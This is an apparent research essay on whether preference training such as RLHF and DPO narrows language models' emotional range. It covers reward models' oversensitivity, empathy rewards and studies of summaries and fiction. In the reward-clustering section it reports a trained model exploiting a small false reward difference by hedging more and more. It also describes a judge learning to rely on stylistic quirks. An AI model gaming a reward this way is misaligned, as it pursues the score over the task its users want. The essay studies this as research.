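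In *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models on human-written answers. Giving more weight to preferred answers made the models worse at predicting new human answers than weighting all answers equally. Reassigning the same weights at random did at least as much harm, so unequal weighting matters even when it has nothing to do with quality.

Equal reward also can't make a rare tone more common. If fearful replies start out 15 times rarer than nervous ones, they stay 15 times rarer. So if imitation training has made a tone rare, a reward model that scores tones equally won't reverse that. A higher reward for that tone could, but Yuan and colleagues note that no finite reward can add an answer the starting model never gives.

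The rewards must also be equal for individual replies, not just on average. Suppose all fearful replies score 1, while half of the nervous ones score 0.8 and the other half 1.2. Both tones average 1, but at a β of 0.1 the higher-scoring nervous replies become so much more likely that the share of fearful replies falls from 57% to 26%.

### Whether two users still get different replies

The four tones describe the range of replies to one message, but to see whether a model merges fear with nervousness, we need to compare its replies to two. Suppose the starting model gives the reply suited to fear to a frightened user 80% of the time and to a nervous user 20% of the time. If both kinds of reply get the same reward, training doesn't change those percentages, and the model still responds differently to the two users.

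Now suppose the reply suited to nervousness gets an extra 0.3 in reward for both users, again with a β of 0.1. The frightened user gets the fear reply only 17% of the time, and the nervous user gets it 1% of the time. The odds of the fear reply are still 16 times higher for the frightened user, exactly as before training, so the model still responds to the difference between them. But because the bonus makes the nervousness reply the most likely one for both users, a researcher who read a few replies to each might conclude that the model no longer responded to that difference.

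### Raters who want different responses

Raters may also disagree about which emotional response is best. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, show how penalised training amplifies the majority's preference. They put the usual weight of the penalty, β, between 0.01 and 0.1. If 80% of raters prefer one of two initially equally common replies and β is 0.1, the optimal model gives that reply 99.9999% of the time.

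They add that the model would also settle on one of two synonyms, even if people have no strong preference between them. That depends on how weak the preference is. By their own formula, a 50:50 split changes nothing, while a 51:49 split raises the favoured word only to 60% at a β of 0.1, but to 98% at 0.01. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that with no penalty, even a 51:49 split produces a model that always follows the majority, and they stress that a perfect reward model wouldn't prevent this kind of amplification.

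Disagreement among raters can also favour a reply that none of them likes best. Suppose a third of raters think the hospital message expresses fear, a third nervousness and a third dread. Each rater ranks the reply that matches their own reading first, a general reply such as "I'm sorry, waiting for news is hard" second, and the other two replies joint last. Two thirds of raters then prefer the general reply to any one of the specific replies, while the specific replies tie with one another.

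Bradley-Terry scores of 0 for each specific reply and 0.69 for the general one fit these results exactly. At a β of 0.1, that gap multiplies the general reply's odds by 1,024. If all four replies started with a probability of 25%, the general reply would end at 99.7%.

This supports the narrowing view's premise that neutral wording scores highest when raters disagree, but the result depends on how their judgments are split. If half the raters saw fear and half saw nervousness, the general reply would tie with both specific ones. If 60% saw fear, the reply suited to fear would score highest.

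Comparisons also leave out how much a reply matters to a rater. Suppose each rater would give 10 points to the reply that matches their reading of the emotion, 3 to the general one and 2 to the others. A specific reply would average 4.7 points, but the general reply would still win most comparisons. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks answers by Borda count, the average probability of beating another answer. This ranking can differ from a ranking by average benefit to raters. The two agree if disagreement among raters acts like the same random noise for every answer, but it doesn't when raters read an emotion differently.

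Recording how long raters take to choose could help, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) propose this in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* and show that it makes it possible to recover the average preference even when each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead trained reward models to predict a range of possible scores for each reply, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They judged each reply by a score near the bottom of its range. In one version, this led the reward model to prefer a harmful reply to a safe one 13% of the time, down from 32%. For the hospital message, the same method would favour the general reply, because its lowest rating is 3 and every specific reply's lowest is 2. Scoring replies this way could therefore make a model's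 emotional replies blander while making the model safer.

### DPO has the same optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same penalised objective. They rearranged the formula for the new probabilities to get the reward:

reward(y) = β × log(new(y) / old(y)) + β × log Z

Z is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels when DPO compares two replies. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and adjusts the language model until the formula fits the raters' choices. If raters split evenly between the fearful and nervous replies, the best fit keeps the ratio at 4 to 3. If 57% prefer the nervous reply and β is 0.1, the best fit is again about 6% fear and 94% nervousness. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that DPO has the same problem with raters who want different things.

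However, if a dataset records only one judgement for a pair, it can't show that raters were divided. For that pair alone, DPO's training loss keeps falling as the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. The model can learn that raters are evenly split only if similar pairs elsewhere in the data have the opposite result.

### Where the derivation stops applying

The formula describes the result of ideal training, but developers may stop long before reaching it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) show in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* that without a penalty, the more common of two equally rewarded answers gains probability faster. In their simplified model, the push on each answer equals its probability times how far its reward exceeds the average. The average reward in the four-tone example is 0.7, so the push is 0.4 ×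 0.3 = 0.12 for fear and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 for nervousness, which widens fear's lead.

The penalty has almost no effect until the model has moved, so it doesn't prevent this drift in the first steps, but it corrects it later if training continues long enough. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, in a similar simplified setting, training without the penalty eventually leaves only one of the equally good options. With the penalty, the options return to their original proportions if training settles. If training stops partway, the model could have lost some of its range even under a perfectly even reward. Some recent methods for training models to reason drop the penalty, which removes this correction.

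The derivation also assumes that training can set the probability of every reply separately. A real model uses the same parameters for all its replies, so it may not be able to reach the optimum exactly. Dymetman gives an example with three good answers and two bad ones. One imperfect model gives good answers 93% of the time and keeps them in their original proportions. Another gives good answers 98% of the time, but 88% of its output is a single answer. If β is small enough, the second model scores higher on the objective, although the optimum would keep all three good answers.

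Shared parameters can also spread a change to messages no rater saw. If raters reward calm wording in replies to complaints about a bank, the model may start answering the hospital message more calmly too. The formula predicts no such change unless the hospital replies also differ in reward. This spread could merge tones that no reward model compared, or it could help the model learn a useful distinction from fewer examples.

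Kim and Khalid found that the range of candidate replies also limits training. The reward is a guess for replies unlike any that raters compared, so equal treatment of fear and nervousness in the data doesn't guarantee equal scores for those replies.

### What equal reward implies for hidden states

The formula contains only the probabilities of replies, and many different hidden states could produce the same probabilities, so we can't infer anything about hidden states directly from it. The reward model's hidden states are also separate from the language model's, so if the reward model merged fear with nervousness, the language model would not automatically do the same.

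If the starting model already answered frightened and nervous users differently, the formula implies that it would still do so at the optimum under equal reward. Its hidden states would therefore have to differ in some way between the two users. If the starting model answered both users alike, the formula gives no reason for its hidden states either to keep them apart or to merge them.

A model that gives a narrow range of replies may still be able to describe the alternatives. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models that were supposed to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls, though they could describe the intended distribution. Likewise, a model that nearly always answers in the nervous tone might be able to list the other tones and how often each would be appropriate.

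## How reward models score emotional language

If a reward model gave equal scores to replies suited to fear and replies suited to nervousness, ideal training would not change how often the language model gives one relative to the other. Existing reward models often give different scores even to equally good answers. Their scores depend on whether a word is pleasant or unpleasant, how common it is and sometimes whether it is capitalized. Researchers have also built rewards for empathy, and at least one of these checks whether a model names the user's emotion correctly. But there seems to be no published test of whether a reward model scores a reply to a frightened user higher when it suits fear than when it suits nervousness.

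### Scores for every word

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty on the public RewardBench leaderboard. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies had about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma, including emoji and fragments of code.

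They then looked up the words in two sentiment lexicons, one of which rates words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Positive words scored higher, as they should for this question. The researchers also fitted separate lines to the positive and negative words to measure how much the score changed with each step in sentiment. The line for positive words was steeper in eight of the ten models.

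Fear, nervousness, guilt and regret are all unpleasant. If reward scores change little from one negative word to another, a reward model might give nearly the same score to a reply that calls a hospital appointment "terrifying" and one that calls it "nerve-racking".

This is weak evidence, though. "Terror" and "unease" are both bad answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, so there is little reason to expect a reward model to rank one above the other. The lexicons also measure only how positive a word is. If they give fear and guilt the same rating, the analysis can't show whether a reward model scores the two differently. And a comforting reply may contain hardly any negative words. A reply suited to fear may differ from one suited to nervousness mostly in the help it offers.

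When the researchers asked for the worst thing ever instead of the best, negative words scored higher, and on average their line became the steeper of the two. So the weak response to negative words comes at least partly from the question. However, only five of the ten models showed this reversal, whereas nine showed the original pattern when asked for the "best" thing.

The researchers suspect, but did not test, that the usual instructions to raters contribute to the problem. Developers ask raters which answer is better, not which is worse, and this may make reward models more sensitive to differences among good answers than among bad ones.

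Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers adjusted for sentiment, this advantage was statistically significant in two models for the "best" question, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". If the same happened in replies to upset users, reward models would tend to score "worried" above "apprehensive" even when "apprehensive" fitted better, as the narrowing view predicts.

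The models also differed greatly, even when they came from the same developer. One model, based on Gemma 2 2B, gave its highest scores to words such as "love" and "wonder" and its lowest to slurs and words for violent crimes. Another, based on Llama 3.2 3B, ranked "freedom" highest and mostly fragments of code lowest. A finding about how one reward model treats emotional language may therefore not apply to another.

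Some score differences had nothing to do with meaning. The Gemma model gave "LOVE" 4.56 and "Love" 4.28. If a developer used these raw scores with a β of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of "LOVE" over "Love" by about 17.

### Different scores for equally good answers

Viswanathan and colleagues call this fault oversensitivity. They judge a reward model by two probabilities, where r is the score and ε is a small gap that still counts as a tie:

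discriminative ability = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, if a is better than b)

specificity = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, if a and b are equally good)

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. In one example, the prompt asks for the name of a winner at Wimbledon in 2019. The reward model Skywork V1 gave −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. Both answers are correct, but Farah scored 18 points below Djokovic and slightly below Jack Sock, who won nothing there that year and got −18.8.

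The researchers tested four popular reward models on questions with several correct answers. They counted two scores as tied if they differed by no more than 10% of the spread of scores for that question. The table also shows the results of their remedy, which they call reward clustering:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw → clustered | Specificity, raw → clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% → 97.4% | 42.4% → 52.5% |
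| Skywork V2 | 98.1% → 96.0% | 45.2% → 50.4% |
| GRM | 97.0% → 82.6% | 41.4% → 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% → 85.4% | 35.4% → 56.0% |

A reward model can score every good answer above every bad one and still give equally good answers very different scores. If good answers score from 0.6 to 1.4 and bad ones from −0.4 to 0.4, the model would have perfect accuracy on a benchmark that only compares good answers with bad ones. But two equally good answers could differ by 0.8.

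Reward clustering starts by scoring each answer several times while randomly switching off a small part of the reward model. The variation between runs shows roughly how uncertain the score is. The method then groups answers whose scores probably differ by less than a chosen amount and gives every answer in a group the same whole-number reward. In the researchers' setup, the method increased average training time by 15%.

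They also showed how a language model can exploit a small false difference. They built a reward model from pairs of answers. In 80% of the pairs, the preferred answer was the correct one. In the other 20%, the answers were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". A language model trained on the raw scores hedged more and more, and eventually got worse at the task. Its answer to a riddle about a place that is hard to leave began, "I am a Casino possibly a nightclub or a bar". With clustering, it hedged much less.

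This experiment is relevant to emotional language because the narrowing view assumes that raters slightly favour cautious wording. A preference for caution in a fifth of the comparisons was enough to change how the model wrote, although the researchers added it deliberately.

Clustering also helped with the four existing reward models, clearly improving the trained language model in ten of 24 comparisons on maths and instruction-following tests and never making it clearly worse. But if the real difference between a reply suited to fear and one suited to nervousness is small, clustering could put both in the same group, and a developer trying to remove false distinctions might remove a fine but real one.

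### Missing real differences and inventing false ones

A reward model can miss a real difference between replies, invent a false one, or do both. Suppose a frightened user could get a reply suited to fear, the same reply in slightly different words, or a reply suited to nervousness:

| Reward model | Suited to fear | Suited to fear, reworded | Suited to nervousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
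| Misses the real difference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Invents a false difference | 1 | 1.4 | 0 |
| Does both | 1 | 1.4 | 1 |

The equal rewards in the second row don't by themselves teach a language model the difference between fear and nervousness, or remove it. In the third row, one wording crowds out the other, so the model's phrasing becomes less varied, but the user still gets a reply suited to fear.

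The last row is the most worrying because, if the bonus also applies when the user is nervous, there is no penalty for a poor fit to stop that wording from taking over the replies to both users. On this account, false differences narrow the range of wording, and missed differences remove the penalty that would have limited the narrowing.

The evidence that reward models are oversensitive is much stronger than the evidence that they miss differences between negative emotions. But neither the single-word study nor the one by Viswanathan and colleagues tested replies to people in distress.

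### Rewards built for empathy

Several newer rewards score separate parts of empathy. In *PERM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had a language model write an analysis of the user's state before each reply. A second language model then gave three scores. "Resonation" measures whether the analysis identifies the user's emotion, its cause and the need behind it. "Expression" measures whether the reply suits that emotion and sounds natural, and "reception" measures whether the user would feel supported. A penalty discourages long-winded or flattering replies.

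The reward combines the three scores with a harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down sharply. Suppose a model misreads the user and gets 0.25 for resonation, but its warm reply gets 1 for each of the others. The ordinary average is 0.75, while the harmonic mean is:

3 / (1/0.25 + 1/1 + 1/1) = 0.5

This limits how far a pleasant tone can make up for a misunderstanding.

Training with this reward raised Qwen2.5 7B's score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, from 60.1 to 66.6, while training with a leading general-purpose reward model raised it only to 62.3. When Wang and colleagues left out resonation, the reward for understanding the user, their method also reached only 62.3. Leaving out expression lowered the score only to 66.2, so resonation accounted for most of the method's advantage.

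After training with the general-purpose reward model, the language model's score for reasoning about emotions rose slightly, from 12.4 to 12.9 out of 20. This counts against the idea that any ordinary preference reward damages emotional understanding. However, a language model scored the test, and it may miss some of the same distinctions that a reward model does. Human participants found PERM's replies more empathetic than those from the general-purpose reward 67% of the time on the EQ-Bench3 scenarios, but they were evenly split on more everyday conversations.

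In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) built a companion chatbot on the premise that people want different kinds of empathy. A reply that feels natural to an expressive person may feel intrusive to a reserved one. Their judge therefore infers a profile of the user from the conversation and rewards the chatbot only if its reply suits that user better than a reference reply does.

The judge itself was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that multiplied a score for its reasoning by a score for its verdict. When only the verdict was rewarded, the training score quickly levelled off and performance on held-out data then fell. The judge had learned to rely on quirks of style and gave weak reasons. Scoring the reasoning as well prevented this.

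The finished judge chose the better reply 93% of the time on conversations like those in its training data, but only 69% of the time when a different language model had written the replies. WorldPM, a conventional reward model that gives a single score, got 98% and 78%. The judge faced a stricter test, because it had to choose correctly with the two replies in both orders. Still, Zhang and colleagues' results give no reason to think a single score is worse at ranking empathetic replies. A single score may be a problem mainly because it is easier to exploit.

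A judge may also recognise empathy in general without recognising its parts. In *From Measurement to Expertise*, Shayegani, Suh and colleagues (2025) took 672 conversations in which people had rated an AI assistant's empathy on several dimensions, and asked GPT-4 to classify the assistant's messages as empathetic or not. GPT-4's answers agreed better with the average rating than with the rating for any single dimension. The researchers concluded that language models grasp empathy generally rather than in detail.

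That conclusion may be too strong. An average of several ratings contains less random error than any one of them, so it would be easier to predict even if GPT-4 understood every dimension equally well. GPT-4 was also only prompted, and it might have done better after training on such ratings. The study did train a reward model on the users' ratings, but that model's scores correlated with the ratings at only 0.43, so the scores explained about 18% of the variation.

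More recent rewards are more specific. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Empathy to Personalized Empathy*, extended PERM with a judge that writes new criteria for each user, based on that person's history and personality. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average score of Qwen3 8B's replies rose from 3.73 to 4.53, compared with 4.24 for the original PERM. The same judge had supplied the rewards during training, so the model might only have learned to produce replies that this judge scores highly, but scores from a different judge also rose, from 2.86 to 3.58. The reward measures how well a reply suits a person, which could include how they handle fear, but it has no separate score for matching a specific emotion.

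*RLVER* (2025) rewards a model according to the emotions of a simulated user, in conversations of up to ten turns. A model trained this way could learn the difference between fear and nervousness without either being named, but only if the simulated user reacts differently to replies suited to each. *FACES* (2026), a method for conversations that include images, scores the model's understanding of the emotion separately from its understanding of the situation, its strategy and the outcome of its reply.

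### Rewarding the correct emotion label

The reward in *Kardia-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) checks the emotion most directly. The model writes its understanding of the user, its reasoning, an emotion label and then a reply. A third of the reward depends on whether the label is correct, a third on the format, and a third on a judge's score for qualities such as relevance, empathy and safety.

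They compared this reward with two others. One came from a reward model trained on preference judgements, and the other measured how similar a reply was to a reference reply. The table shows how often each model named the correct emotion:

| Model | Imitation training only | With preference reward | With similarity reward | With Kardia-R1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 65.5% | 35.1% | 65.6% | 65.8% |
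| Qwen2.5 7B | 66.4% | 44.9% | 66.3% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 2B | 64.1% | 43.2% | 64.1% | 64.3% |
| Gemma 7B | 63.9% | 29.4% | 62.9% | 64.5% |

With the preference reward, accuracy was 21 to 35 percentage points lower than after imitation training alone. This is the most direct evidence that training on a preference reward can make a model worse at naming specific emotions. It also isolates the effect better than comparing a base model with a finished chat model, because all four versions learned from the same conversations.

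The similarity reward had almost no effect on accuracy, even though it compares replies rather than checking the emotion label. A reward can therefore preserve a model's ability to name emotions without checking the label, so something specific to the preference reward probably caused the drop in accuracy. It may have given higher scores to outputs that happened to contain wrong labels, or the models may have stopped writing the label in the expected form. The results also don't show which emotions the models confused, so we can't tell whether they stopped distinguishing fear from nervousness.

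With the preference reward, Gemma 2B's accuracy at naming emotions fell by 21 points, but the empathy rating of its responses stayed at about 3.7 out of 5. In the other three models, empathy ratings fell along with accuracy.

None of this shows that a reward can measure whether a reply fits a specific emotion. The Kardia-R1 reward checks the label, but a model could correctly write "afraid" and then give advice suited to nervousness. Kardia-R1's judge might give that reply a lower empathy score, and PERM's judge might give it a lower expression score, but neither Yuan and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues tested whether their judges do this for neighbouring emotions.

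### Swapping one emotion for its neighbour

A direct test would change only the emotion in a message or reply and compare the rewards. The closest existing method is *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024). *RATE* uses GPT-4o to rewrite texts so that one attribute changes, such as turning a negative film review into a positive one, and measures how the reward changes.

Comparing a text with a single rewrite can be misleading because GPT-4o changes more than it was asked to. Reber and colleagues added typos to reviews that began with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to make them begin with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. The reward stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o rewrote the review to begin with a vowel again, which suggests that the corrections raised it, not the change of letter. RATE therefore compares the first rewrite with the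 second, so that both texts have the same accidental corrections.

The measured effect of sentiment on several leading reward models was larger with this method than in a simple comparison of positive and negative texts. The study did not compare different negative emotions.

For that, a researcher could write pairs of messages that describe the same situation but suggest different emotions, and a reply to suit each message. The first two messages below begin, "The hospital rang. They want me in tomorrow to talk about my scan." The last two begin, "My grandfather died before I got round to visiting him."

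| Emotion | How the message ends | Reply written to suit it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear | "I'm shaking, and I can't stop imagining what they've found." | "That's a lot to carry on your own. You don't know the result yet. Could someone stay with you tonight?" |
| Nervousness | "I've got butterflies, and I keep checking what time I need to leave." | "It's natural to be on edge before an appointment. Shall we write down a few questions to take with you?" |
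| Guilt | "He asked me to come twice, and I said I was busy." | "It hurts to feel you let him down. You could write him the apology you wish you'd made." |
| Regret | "I'd have loved one more afternoon with him." | "It's sad to lose a chance you can't get back. You could ask your family what they remember about him." |

The reward model would score both replies in a pair for both messages. With F for fear and N for nervousness, and with the message given first and the reply second, the test score is:

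match = [r(F, F) − r(F, N)] − [r(N, F) − r(N, N)]

Suppose a reward model gives the fear reply 2.0 and the nervousness reply 1.2 for the frightened user's message, and 0.9 and 1.5 for the nervous user's message. The match score is 0.8 − (−0.6), or 1.4, because the model gives the suitable reply the higher reward each time. If the rewards were instead 1.0 and 1.3 for the first message and 0.4 and 0.7 for the second, the match score would be zero, because the nervousness reply gets 0.3 more for both messages. The subtraction removes any advantage that a reply has with both messages, such as one due to its length.

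A researcher would need hundreds of such pairs, with several rewordings of each reply. A reward model that is oversensitive to wording could give one pair a high match score by chance, and the variation among rewordings would show how large these chance effects usually are. People would also need to choose the better reply for each message, because a reward model can't be wrong about a pair on which readers are evenly divided. A pair of more distant emotions, such as fear and gratitude, would show whether the reward model can match replies to emotions at all.

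Probes could then help explain a match score near zero. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) uses probes to test what reward models encode about six dimensions of preference. Shayegani and colleagues' reward model is also a kind of probe, since they left an existing reward model unchanged and trained only a small network on top of it. Its modest success suggests that a general-purpose reward model encodes something about overall empathy. Nobody seems to have published a probe of reward models for specific emotions.

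One probe should identify the user's emotion, and another should predict whether the reply suits it. The second matters because many reward models calculate the score as a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Suppose one number is +1 for a frightened user and −1 for a nervous one, and another is +1 for a fear reply and −1 for a nervousness reply. The reply fits when the two numbers have the same sign, but no weighted sum of them scores both fitting combinations above both mismatched ones, so an earlier layer has to combine them.

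If the second probe succeeded but the match score was still near zero, the reward model would be computing the fit but not using it in its score. Changing only the final weights might then fix this. *BiasReducer* (2026) edits only those weights to correct for attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy. If only the first probe succeeded, developers would probably have to retrain more of the reward model, using comparisons in which the better reply depends on the user's emotion.

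## Whether preference-trained models write with a narrower emotional range

Preference training often makes a model's writing less emotional. Studies from 2026 found weaker sentiment in summaries and more neutral sentences in fiction, but Google's Gemma 3 expresses more distress after tuning than before. The evidence that tuned models express fewer distinct emotions is much weaker, because most studies measure only how positive, negative or neutral the writing is.

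### Three changes that look like flattening

Writing can seem flat because its emotions are less intense, because its average tone has shifted, or because it contains fewer distinct emotions. Suppose a model replies to three users, and training changes its replies in one of these ways:

| | Frightened user | Nervous user | Grieving user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | "That's terrifying." | "That's really nerve-racking." | "That's heartbreaking." |
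| Lower intensity | "That's a bit scary." | "That's slightly nerve-racking." | "That's sad." |
| More positive tone | "That's terrifying, but help is coming." | "That's really nerve-racking, but you're ready." | "That's heartbreaking, but you were loved." |
| Fewer distinct emotions | "That's awful." | "That's awful." | "That's awful." |

The model treats the three users alike only in the last row. "Awful" is about as strong as the words it replaces, so a measure of intensity would not detect this change.

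A researcher can count distinct emotions with the effective number, the exponential of the Shannon entropy. A model that uses four emotions equally often has an effective number of 4. If it uses one of them 97% of the time and each of the others 1%, the effective number is about 1.2.

The average level of an emotion can rise while its range shrinks. Chen and Chen (2026), in *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals*, asked tuned models to polish human-written messages. A classifier trained on human text gave higher distress scores to messages polished by Llama 3.1 8B, whatever their original level of distress, with a rise of 0.61 standard deviations for the calmest writers. After polishing, the classifiers kept 93% of their ability to rank messages by emotional intensity, but only 42% of their ability to rank them by toxicity. If polished messages all sound alike, the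 reason may therefore be a loss of rudeness more than a loss of emotion. Chen and Chen tested no base models, so their results don't show what preference training contributed.

### Summaries that turn neutral

Krasitskii and colleagues compared models before and after preference training. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, using only texts that a classifier judged clearly positive or negative. They trained some versions only by imitation, and trained others further with DPO or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method. A fixed classifier then scored the sentiment of the summaries.

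The researchers report that the variance of these scores fell by 30% to 40% with PPO and by 25% to 30% with DPO. Their individual results cover a wider range:

| Training after imitation | Penalty strength, β | Sentiment variance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.210 | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 0.168 | −20% |
| DPO | 0.2 | 0.152 | −28% |
| DPO | 0.5 | 0.141 | −33% |
| PPO | 0.05 | 0.184 | −12% |
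| PPO | 0.1 | 0.121 | −42% |
| PPO | 0.2 | 0.073 | −65% |

A change looks larger when measured by variance than on the original scale, because variance squares each score's distance from the average. If every score moved a fifth of the way towards the average, the variance would fall by 36%. A 30% to 40% fall in variance corresponds to scores about 16% to 23% closer to the average.

Lower variance also doesn't necessarily mean neutral writing, since summaries that were all equally gloomy would have zero variance. Neutrality is the more likely explanation, though, because in a small human check, three people compared 50 pairs of summaries and gave the preference-trained model an average of 2.1 for expressiveness, against 3.4 for the imitation-trained one.

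The effect of the penalty is hard to explain. It pulls a model back towards its imitation-trained version, so a stronger penalty should bring the variance closer to 0.210. In the table, a stronger penalty moves the variance further from 0.210 with both PPO and DPO. Krasitskii and colleagues still attribute most of the loss to the penalty, arguing that it discourages rare words, which often carry sentiment. But the penalty discourages a word only when training has made it more likely than it was at the start. If training worked ideally, the penalty couldn't make summaries more neutral than those the model wrote before preference training.

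In their results, 82% of the penalty's own influence was negative, compared with 58% of the reward model's. These figures are not parts of one total, so 82% is not the penalty's share of the pressure against emotional words, although they describe it that way.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Multilingual Sentiment-Aware Text Summarization* (Krasitskii, Gelbukh and colleagues, 2026), does divide up the suppression, attributing 62% to the penalty and 28% to the reward. It compared summaries with the original texts in eight languages. English summaries had 25% less sentiment variance than the originals, and Hungarian summaries had 38% less. The team attributes the larger drops in Hungarian, Finnish and Arabic to those languages' complex word forms. But a translation model produced all the non-English texts, and it may have weakened the sentiment of the summaries or the originals.

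The two papers also define the measure differently, one as variance across the whole dataset and the other as variance within a text. Yet both report 0.210 before preference training and 0.121 after PPO, so at least one definition must be wrong. I trust the direction of the result, which the human ratings support, much more than its size or the explanation for it.

The comparison with original texts could show a drop even without preference training. Summaries leave out some of the emotional content. The researchers also selected originals that the classifier scored confidently. Some of those scores would have been too extreme by chance, so the summaries would tend to score milder. Comparing preference-trained models with imitation-trained ones avoids both problems, because the two kinds of model summarize the same texts.

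The task still affects the raters' preferences. A good summary of a furious post might be "The writer is furious with her landlord, who kept the deposit." This names the emotion exactly but in a calm tone, and raters may prefer it to a summary that sounds furious. The same raters might want more warmth in a reply to someone waiting for a medical scan. The classifier could also miss emotion that a summary conveys through events, such as a man setting the table for his late wife. Since it scores only sentiment, it wouldn't show whether a model had replaced every "nervous" with "afraid".

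### Fiction at each stage of tuning

Fiction is a better test of emotional range, because a story can call for any emotion. Li and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 the openings of human stories and asked them to write the rest. A classifier then gave each sentence one emotion label. For stories from *The New Yorker*, the approximate shares were:

| | Conflict | Surprise and curiosity | Neutral | Everything else | Effective number of categories |
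|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human endings | 20% | 21% | 29% | 30% | 3.9 |
| Base model | 47% | 33% | 13% | 7% | 3.2 |
| Final tuned model | 7.5% | 13% | 45% | 34.5% | 3.3 |

I calculated the last two columns from the published shares. The tuned model writes far less conflict than the base model or the human authors, so its fiction is more muted. But it spreads its sentences across the four categories about as evenly as the base model does, so by this very coarse measure its mix of emotions is different but about as narrow.

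The base model may also be less dramatic than it looks. Its sentences averaged about 41 words, compared with 15 for the tuned model and 16 for the human authors. A long sentence has more room for something dramatic, and the classifier gave each sentence only one label. The gap between the tuned model and the human authors doesn't have this problem, because their sentences were about the same length.

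Three other model families changed in the same direction but ended closer to human writing. Conflict, surprise and curiosity together made up 41% of the human sentences. Tuning lowered their share from 68% to 39% in Qwen2.5 32B, from 68% to 35% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 55% to 33% in Gemma 3 12B. In these models, tuning mostly removed an excess of drama, whereas in Olmo 3 the share fell to about 20%.

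The clearest effect of preference training in this study was to reduce variation in style. Li and colleagues had each model continue the same opening five times and measured how much the style varied. After imitation training, the variation was 83% of the base model's. After DPO and the final reinforcement learning, it was 37% to 43%. The model had the same instructions at every tuned stage, so a change of prompt can't explain the second drop.

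None of this shows what happened to similar emotions. When Li and colleagues tested their classifier on 1,000 sentences, it found only 4 of the 32 labelled "nervousness", so they rely only on broad families of emotion.

An older comparison, *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), found that GPT-4's stories tended more towards happy endings than human stories did. Stories of gradual decline made up 14.6% of human stories but 1.3% of GPT-4's, while stories of gradual rise made up 4.4% of human stories and 13.0% of GPT-4's. The paper suggests preference training as a possible cause, but the comparison did not include a base version of GPT-4.

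### What happens when users ask for strong emotion

A model may write mildly because its prompts don't ask for stronger emotion. Kim and Khalid tested whether DPO could teach a model to follow explicit requests for emotional intensity. They gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a prompt with a target valence and arousal, each between −1 and 1, and sampled several replies. A second model, trained on human ratings of text, estimated the valence and arousal of each reply. When one of two replies was clearly closer to the target, it became the preferred answer.

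The trained model's replies shifted toward the requested emotion, but by much less than requested. Their valence changed by only 0.26 for each point of change in the request, and their arousal by 0.13. When asked for a valence of 1, the model wrote replies that averaged about 0.19. Requested and achieved valence still had a correlation of 0.94, because correlation measures how consistently the two rise together, regardless of how much the replies change.

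Kim and Khalid attribute these mild replies to the candidates available to DPO, which were all mild. Even the most extreme reply sampled for each prompt averaged only about 0.22 from neutral in valence and about 0.13 in arousal. The preference signal can't be the reason, because it favoured extreme writing whenever the request was extreme.

They then trained on more extreme targets and sampled 16 candidates at a higher temperature, which makes unusual wording more likely. The response to valence rose from 0.26 to 0.40 in Llama and reached 0.44 in Qwen3 8B. For one headline about autism research, the original version called the news "a very encouraging development", while the new one began "I'm thrilled to hear". The response to arousal hardly improved in Llama and varied widely between training runs.

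The experiment supports the proposed explanation, but it changed the targets, temperature and number of candidates together, so it's unclear how much each contributed. The measuring model may also be partly responsible for the shortfall, because it was trained on mostly neutral text and such models tend to give extreme writing scores that are too moderate. A second measuring model gave the same result, but it could have the same problem, and no people rated the replies.

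Kim and Khalid measured only intensity. They also don't report how well Llama followed the requests before their DPO training, so the results don't show that this training narrowed Llama's emotional range. Earlier preference training may also have made the candidates mild.

### The same human answers with different weights

If missing candidates were the whole explanation, preference training on a full range of human answers should do no harm. Yuan and colleagues tested this in *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?*, though not for emotional writing. They used answers that people had written and voted on in Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum and on Stack Exchange. They trained all versions of a model on the same answers and varied only how much each answer counted.

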